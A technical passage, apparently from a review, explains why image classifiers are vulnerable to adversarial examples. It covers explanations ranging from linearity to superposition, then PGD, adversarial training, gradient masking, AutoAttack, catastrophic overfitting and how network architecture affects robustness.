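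The next premise is that in high dimensions, a tiny change to every pixel can shift a weighted sum a long way if each change has the right sign. Together these premises imply that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point in input space. Any large enough perturbation that points broadly along the gradient will fool the network, so adversarial examples should fill wide regions instead of isolated pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by moving an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and recording the ten class scores. The scores changed along nearly straight segments, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes.

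A linear score also keeps growing far from the training data, where nothing justifies confidence. Given 10,000 images of random noise, the maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, softmax regression for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none.

The linear explanation accounts for transfer only if different networks trained on the same task also learn similar weights. If they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, their gradients will point in similar directions. A change that fools one network will then tend to fool the others, and they should assign the changed input to the same wrong class.

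Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving softmax regression and an RBF network digits that had fooled a maxout network. Softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the maxout network for 54.6% of the digits, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Part of that gap arises because the RBF network makes fewer errors overall. When only the digits that each model got wrong are counted, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

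Even 54.3% is far above chance, since there are nine wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the RBF network's agreement to a linear component in its behaviour, noting that it agreed with softmax regression at almost the same rate (53.6%). Some digits look alike, however, so any classifier may mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The extra agreement with softmax regression supports the linear account, but Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this account doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

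### How linear is the path to an adversarial example?

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes an exactly linear function within each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) wrote an algorithm that finds every region boundary on the straight line between two images. They reasoned that if the linear explanation is right, an image and its FGSM-perturbed copy should lie in the same region.

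The line between them actually crossed many regions. It also crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of normally trained networks. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so this wasn't true in every case. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that this falsified the explanation's basic assumption.

They also conceded that the explanation does not need exact linearity, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same gradient. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error above 250%.

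This is a more serious objection, but it measures the whole gradient, while the attack depends on only one component of it. The exact change in the loss is

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) - L(x,\,y) = \int_0^1 \nabla_x L(x+t\delta,\,y)\cdot\delta \; dt,$$

so FGSM works as long as the slope in the direction of $\delta$ stays high enough on average. The gradient can change a great deal in all other directions without affecting the result. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove that this weaker kind of linearity is enough in one setting. They show that in fully connected networks with random weights, a relatively tiny step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with a probability that approaches one as the networks and their inputs grow. Their proof needs approximate linearity only along that step. It concerns untrained networks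 and L2 steps, so it shows that the reply is coherent without proving that it holds for trained image classifiers.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines, which makes them more linear than ordinary networks. Linearity alone therefore doesn't explain why networks are easy to fool. A steep slope that continues for some distance helps the attacker, but a flat function is also linear, and the phrase "too linear" doesn't distinguish between them.

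### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already disputed the argument from dimension. The shift $w\cdot\delta$ grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does $w\cdot x$ if weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the relative effect of the attack stays constant. They trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, first on 28 × 28 images and then on copies enlarged to 200 × 200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the enlarged digits have more than 50 times as many pixels.

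Enlarging a digit, however, adds pixels without adding information, so the image and weights stay as closely aligned as before. Montanari and Wu note that for a typical input of length $\sqrt{d}$, which is not aligned with the weights, a linear function's output is of the same order as the length of its weight vector, so a step of length 1 can reverse the output's sign. That step becomes smaller relative to the input as $d$ grows. The argument from dimension therefore depends on how closely real images align with the weights, not just on the number of pixels.

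Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional linear problem without adversarial examples. In their 100 × 100 images, the left half is random noise and the right half is either all black or all white. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. This refutes the claim that linearity in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, though Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote, more cautiously, that a linear model *can* have them.

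Linear classifiers fail somewhat differently from deep networks. The changes that fool a linear model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s are plainly visible and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are almost invisible and look like noise.

Tanay and Griffin propose an alternative explanation, based on the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A decision boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part but tilt so far outside it that it passes very close to the data. The test images barely vary in the direction of the tilt, so the tilt has little effect on test accuracy.

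They give an example in which the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. But for a typical point one unit from the centre, the distance to the boundary falls from about 0.99 to 0.16. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary with a perturbation about a sixth as large, in a direction in which natural images barely vary.

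Regularisation controls how far a linear classifier's boundary tilts. With very little regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit chance features of the training set. As regularisation increases, it approaches the boundary of a classifier that compares an image with the average of each class. This is consistent with the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose linear classifiers were harder to fool when trained with heavier weight decay. Tanay and Griffin believe that proper regularisation can avoid the strongest adversarial examples, but their mathematics covers only flat boundaries, and they call their picture of deep networks a severe oversimplification.

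*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. If so, adversarial changes should stay closer to the natural images, and the paper finds that they do when training uses stronger attacks.

Tilting that comes from overfitting doesn't explain transfer very well, because networks trained on different images would overfit to different chance patterns. Tilting explains transfer better if the low-variance directions carry real information about the class, because training would then tend to make every network use them.

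### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that predict the class of new images but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses them because they improve its accuracy. In their account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns.

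Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, summarise the key experiment. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that a network assigned each to a chosen target class, and then relabelled each image with that class. For example, a dog picture altered to be classified as a cat was labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these images, whose labels look wrong to a person, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It classified up to 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that also applies to natural images.

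The linear explanation is compatible with this result. If the first network is roughly linear, its perturbations point along its own weights, and a second network trained on them will learn similar weights. Montanari and Wu also see no conflict between fragile features and approximate linearity. But Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the type of model designers choose, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to the data and the training objective. If the data are mainly responsible, a new architecture trained for accuracy on the same images should learn many of the same fragile features.

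Menn and colleagues dispute that the important features are invisible to people. A perturbation from one network looks like noise, so they averaged perturbations from 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each image. The averages, shown as negatives, resembled the object in the original photograph. Twelve people, choosing from 20 classes, correctly identified 80.7% of these averages. Adding the averaged perturbations to the photographs with a budget of 0.02 lowered the mean accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%.

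Averaging keeps what the networks have in common and removes the rest, so the experiment is good evidence that people can recognise part of what transfers. It is weaker evidence about the noise-like remainder of a single perturbation, which could still contain predictive patterns that people can't see.

### Feature superposition

Since 2025, two groups have developed an explanation that looks inside the network, at how it stores what it has learned. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. There isn't room to give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, so the directions overlap. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and unit direction $v_i$, the value that the network reads out for feature $j$ is

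$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i), \qquad h=\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

When features overlap, each one's reading includes interference summed over the others. This sum stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with 100 others, raising each of those by 0.05 adds 0.5 to its reading. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

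Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so for ResNet18, a convolutional network, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that try to separate a layer's activity into features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the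 network uses.

In the last stage of ResNet18, an attack with many gradient steps activated 2.8 times as many of these features as unaltered images did, but FGSM activated only 1.02 times as many. Interference at that depth may therefore matter more for strong attacks than for FGSM.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class of any altered input. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and adding classes without adding dimensions made the network less robust. The first case, like Tanay and Griffin's example of half-black and half-white images, is a linear model in which the attacker can change the answer only by changing the true class.

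Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and checked how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the classes not directly involved. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network that has enough dimensions for its classes, although earlier layers may also hold features in superposition. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as the representation shrank from 29 effective dimensions to 6. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities, whereas Tanay and Griffin expect it to remove them. These correlations describe the form of an attack, not how large it must be to succeed, so they don't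 decide between the two views.

Stevinson and colleagues also used the artificial task to test transfer directly. They changed how often features occurred together in the training data, which determined how similarly different networks arranged them. Transfer between networks averaged 5% when features occurred independently, 33% when they occurred in pairs and 98% when a pattern linked all the classes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. The networks in each comparison differed only in their random starting point, so the experiment doesn't show whether a convolutional network and a transformer would arrange the same features similarly enough for attacks to transfer in the same way.

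## Stronger attacks and adversarial training

FGSM's single step can miss an adversarial example if the loss curves within the budget. Suppose that brightening one pixel by $\delta$, up to the limit $\epsilon$, gives a two-class network the loss $L(\delta) = 0.2 + \sin(\pi\delta/\epsilon)$. The slope is positive at the start, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full $\epsilon$. There the loss is 0.2 again, and the network still gives the right class a probability of 82%. At $\epsilon/2$, however, the loss is 1.2 and the probability is only 30%, so the network misclassifies the image. An attack that moved by $\epsilon/4$ and recomputed the gradient before each step would find this adversarial example in two steps.

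*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) traces the multi-step version of FGSM to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio in 2016. Over the next four years, the usual test of robustness grew from one gradient step to a set of four different attacks, and many networks that had looked robust failed the expanded test.

### Projected gradient descent

The multi-step attack became the standard test after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it under the name of projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

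1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by cutting any change larger than $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon$ and returning any pixel outside the valid range to its limit.
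4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from new random points, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network.

Without the limit on pixel values, one step is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{t},\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, so PGD could easily stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss than PGD finds, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand other gradient attacks too.

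### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues also wrote down what adversarial training should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because its true class has a probability of at most one half. If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, very few images can have adversarial examples within the budget. PGD only approximates the worst case, though, so a low loss on PGD examples is not a guarantee.

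The algorithm takes a batch of training images, runs PGD against the current weights, and updates the weights on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case image. The theorem assumes smooth functions and exact maxima, neither of which holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The FGSM training of Goodfellow and colleagues is a faster version that takes only one attack step and also trains on the unaltered images. With $N$ attack steps per update, adversarial training takes roughly $N$ times as long as standard training.

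Mądry and colleagues trained two convolutional networks in this way. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer, and its training attack took 40 steps. The CIFAR-10 network was a wide ResNet, and its training attack took 7 steps of size 2/255. The last row of the table gives accuracy on examples made for a separately trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
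|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Longer PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on a copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

With standard training, the same MNIST network was 99.2% accurate on clean images but only 6.4% accurate under FGSM. Adversarial training therefore helped greatly, though the MNIST results overstate its benefit because the digits are nearly black and white, and an attacker needs a budget of 0.5 to turn every image a uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, more than half the images still had adversarial examples after adversarial training, and clean accuracy was about eight points below the 95.2% that standard training gave. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that newer robust models lose less clean accuracy but still lose some. Mądry and colleagues also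 found that adversarial training needs larger networks than standard training does.

For small networks, an exact method can check how much an attack overestimates robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and used mixed-integer programming, an exact search, to compute their true robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The network trained with PGD had a true robust accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 97.66% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts, so the attack missed adversarial examples on only about 1% of images. The exact method is too slow for larger networks or for budgets as high as 0.3.

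### Gradient masking

A network can also withstand PGD because its gradients give the attacker no useful direction. The simplest cause is a saturated output. Take a two-class network whose score for the right class is higher than the other score by $g$. The probability of the right class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x g .$$

If $g = 5$, the factor $1-p$ is about 0.0067. This small factor doesn't hinder FGSM or PGD, since they use only the gradient's sign. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the gap to 500 and shrinks $1-p$ to about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. But the multiplication doesn't change which score is higher, so the network labels every image as it did before and has the same adversarial examples.

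Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found almost this situation in a CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues. A version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, because nearly all the gradient entries were zero. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradients and made the attack far more effective, and a combination of attacks brought the model's robust accuracy down to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues' own estimate was close, at 43.17%, but anyone who ran only ordinary PGD on the model would have overestimated its robust accuracy by nearly a factor of two.

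### The defences of 2018

Many designers masked gradients without meaning to. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The designers of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

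| Defence | Method | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | trains on attacks against the encoded images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | rebuilds the image from clean patches or after dropping pixels | over 60% | 0% |
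| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | moves the image towards more probable images | 46% | 9% |

The designers of thermometer encoding drew on the linear explanation and tried to make the network less linear. They encoded a pixel value of 0.66, for example, as six ones followed by four zeros. This encoding changes in jumps, which have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept the jumps when running the network but replaced them with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Against this attack, the encoding alone gave no measurable protection. Combining it with adversarial training worked worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

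For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over many resizings computationally impossible. Another defence, which switched off random units, had been tested only against a one-step attack before publication. The averaged gradient reduced its accuracy to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Their one partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with a similar one from an image generator and kept 55% of its accuracy on MNIST.

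The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained on adversarial examples. PGD training, by Mądry and colleagues, had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The other defence had a reported accuracy of only about 15% against perturbations half as large. Athalye and colleagues could not lower either figure.

They also list signs that a network may be masking its gradients: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack without access to the gradients beats a white-box attack, or random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Attacks should also succeed more often with a larger budget, and on every image with an unlimited one. The results in Mądry and colleagues' table pass the first two checks, since PGD does more damage than FGSM and direct attacks do more than transferred ones. A network can pass all of these checks and still mask its gradients to some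 degree.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 the usual advice was to design a new attack for each defence, which made results hard to compare and heavily dependent on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting settings. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

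The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and its loss tends to level off early, so more iterations don't necessarily make it stronger.

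The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss. For a correctly classified image with class scores $z$, this loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the second and third highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the fraction unchanged, which removes the problem of the saturated output. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

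The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. It uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks fell only slightly, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for networks trained against PGD but failed badly for some others.

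Each of the four attacks failed badly in some cases, so a test that uses all four is less likely to miss a weakness that one attack fails to find. The cross-entropy attack left one CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 89.48%, while the attack with the rescaled loss reduced it to zero. FAB did not fool another model on any image, but Square Attack lowered that model's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

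Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack for RobustBench because it combines white-box and black-box attacks, needs no tuning, and had lowered almost every published robustness figure. The maintainers run the attacks themselves instead of relying on submitted results. They exclude networks with zero gradients, networks with random outputs, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every input, because no standard attack was reliable against these. *VanillaBench* still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

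AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. For the model on which FAB had failed, AutoAttack gave an accuracy under attack of 18.50%, but 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered this to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. The leaderboard also accepts lower figures from other attacks.

### How a weak attack can reverse a ranking

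Testing with PGD alone can make the less robust of two models look better, as happened with two of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested. Under the cross-entropy version of PGD at 8/255, a model by Zhang and Xu kept 71.40% accuracy and one by Carmon and colleagues kept 61.74%. Under AutoAttack, the first model's accuracy was 36.45% and the second's was 59.53%.

These models differ in training method, but differences in architecture could cause the same error. Changing the activation function, a normalisation layer or the way a network combines its features can change the size of the scores and the shape of the loss. If researchers test two architectures only with FGSM or a short PGD run, one may have higher robust accuracy only because its gradients are masked. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that widening a network with standard training made it more accurate under one-step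 attacks, but this is little evidence of how it would perform under stronger ones.

AutoAttack reduces this risk without removing it. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, every model in its public collection was a ResNet or a wide ResNet. The benchmark's early results are therefore better evidence of AutoAttack's reliability on convolutional networks than on transformers or newer designs. Comparing architectures carefully also requires checking for signs of masking and trying an attack adapted to each design.

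### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks can learn to mask their gradients during training even when nobody designs them to. This happens most clearly when the training attack takes a single step. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at 8/255. Its accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When they started each FGSM step from a random point in the budget, robust accuracy rose to 44.01%, and slightly longer steps of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for an equally optimised version of PGD training that reached 50.69%. With steps of 16/255, robust accuracy was zero again, with or without a random start.

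Catastrophic overfitting is a failure in which a network that has been gaining robustness suddenly loses all of it. In one run reported in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training images). Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so anyone monitoring training with FGSM alone would have thought the network had become much more robust.

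To find out what had changed, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss had become so sharply curved that the FGSM step no longer produced harmful perturbations. Training on FGSM examples allows this because a network's training loss can fall either when the network becomes robust or when the one-step attack stops working.

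Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require depth. One filter had become a Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

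Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of the random start to the greater variety of training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a form of PGD training that changed every pixel by exactly $\pm\epsilon$, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit. They argue that a random start makes the changes smaller on average, which keeps them in the region where the linear approximation holds. FGSM with no random start and a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost as high as the 45.60% for the version with a random start.

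A random start also fails at larger budgets, where robust accuracy drops to zero at 10/255, and it can fail later in training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start matters because it helps a network recover after a collapse. FGSM training without a random start also produced robust networks when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead add a penalty that keeps gradients at nearby inputs aligned. The penalty prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments, even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

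*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a feedback loop that starts shortly before the collapse, when the one-step attack begins to produce some training examples that fail to mislead the network. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Researchers have not agreed on a cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a hidden backdoor, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes a gradual drift of the weights.

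Most of these experiments used ResNets. The more limited evidence on vision transformers (ViTs) suggests that they are less prone to the collapse. *SORA* (2026) trained a small ViT with one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images, and tracked a measure that stays near 1 as long as the attack does not distort the loss. The measure stayed close to 1 for the ViT but could drop to about 0.7 for ResNets, which agrees with earlier findings by Lin and colleagues. However, the data sets were small, and ViTs generally perform worse than ResNets on such data. *SORA* includes no ViT experiments on ImageNet, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse even in a convolutional network at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

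If one-step adversarial training collapses for a ResNet but not for a ViT, the ViT will have much higher robust accuracy. Training both models with PGD instead could shrink or reverse the gap.

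## Network size, depth and activation functions

A gap of a few points in robust accuracy between a ViT and a CNN is hard to interpret without knowing how much CNNs differ from one another. Two CNNs of the same size can differ by several points after the same training, and an architectural change that improves robustness under adversarial training may not improve it under standard training.

### Standard training: depth, accuracy and batch normalisation

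Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, disagreed with the linear explanation and argued that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for their task. In their example, one class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, and the vertical images are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by brightness, but a faint change in brightness reverses its classification. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so the attacker has to alter the line itself.

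On real images, the benefit of flexibility depended on the task. With every image scaled to length 1, the average L2 change that fooled a classifier trained to tell 4s from 5s was 0.08 for a linear support vector machine and 0.32 for one with the most flexible kernel tested. When the task was to tell aeroplanes from cars, the averages were only 0.04 and 0.06.

They then trained CNNs with one, two and three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, stopping early where necessary so that all three misclassified about 35% of unaltered images. Adding a second layer made the network clearly harder to fool, but adding a third made little further difference. In a one-layer network, the number of feature maps (the filter responses that a layer outputs) had almost no effect. On ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are CNNs with 16 and 19 layers, were both fooled by changes with a vector length about 0.3% of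 the image's.

Matching clean accuracy removes an important confounder, but each extra layer also added a pooling step. The deeper networks therefore combined information from larger areas of the image, which could explain part of the gain from the second layer.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, compared eight published ImageNet CNNs, ranging from AlexNet (43% error on clean images) to the 152-layer ResNet-152 (25%). They attacked 10,000 images that all eight networks classified correctly. Fooling the more accurate networks generally required larger changes to the images. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the change needed to fool ResNet-152 was about ten times as large, in L2 norm, as the change needed to fool VGG-16.

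This is weak evidence that depth itself helps, because the eight networks also differ in design and training. The three attacks were also weak, because each moved the image along a single direction computed at the start. Like FGSM, they could miss smaller changes that fool the network where the loss is curved.

Normalisation layers can also affect robustness. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of training images, which usually speeds up training. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway and colleagues (2019) found that it lowered accuracy under small adversarial changes and noise by double-digit percentages on five data sets. Most ResNets contain batch normalisation and the standard ViT doesn't, so any difference in robustness between the two under standard training may be partly due to their normalisation layers.

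### Adversarial training: small networks and wide ones

A network that is large enough to learn a task with standard training can be too small to learn it with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest network could classify digits after standard training, but after training against PGD it gave every digit the same label. They reasoned that a decision boundary must be more complicated to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side than to separate only the images.

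Their CIFAR-10 results favour larger networks less clearly. Widening a ResNet raised its accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. The attack therefore succeeded on 45% of the images that the narrow network had classified correctly and 48% of those the wide one had. The wide network was more accurate under PGD because it made fewer errors on unperturbed images.

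Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied this split directly. They define perturbation stability as the share of images whose label the attacker cannot change, whether or not that label is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it is both stable and correctly classified. They trained 34-layer wide ResNets with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

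$$\text{loss on the clean image} + \lambda \times \text{change in the output under attack},$$

so a larger $\lambda$ favours stability over clean accuracy. The width in the table multiplies the number of filters, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps at 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | 76.26% | 84.44% | 84.90% |
| Stability, λ = 6 | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |
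| Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| Robust accuracy, best λ for that width | 48.01% (λ = 9) | 55.61% (λ = 12) | 56.43% (λ = 18) |

The width-10 network was no more robust than the width-5 network when all three networks used the same $\lambda$, but it was the most robust when $\lambda$ was tuned for each network. The effect was larger for a version of the training method used by Mądry and colleagues, where a heavier penalty raised the width-10 network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%. Earlier researchers had tuned $\lambda$ on small networks and reused it on large ones. Using the same training settings for every network can therefore hide the benefit of width, even within one family of architectures.

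Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the lower stability of wide networks. For fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random initial values, they prove that the gradient with respect to the input is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the depth. This upper bound doesn't prove that the gradient grows with width, but the gradients they measured during training were larger in wider networks.

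### Where the layers go

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether robustness depends on which part of a network is large. They started from a wide ResNet with three stages of five residual blocks each, in which the resolution of the feature maps falls from one stage to the next. A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. They adversarially trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

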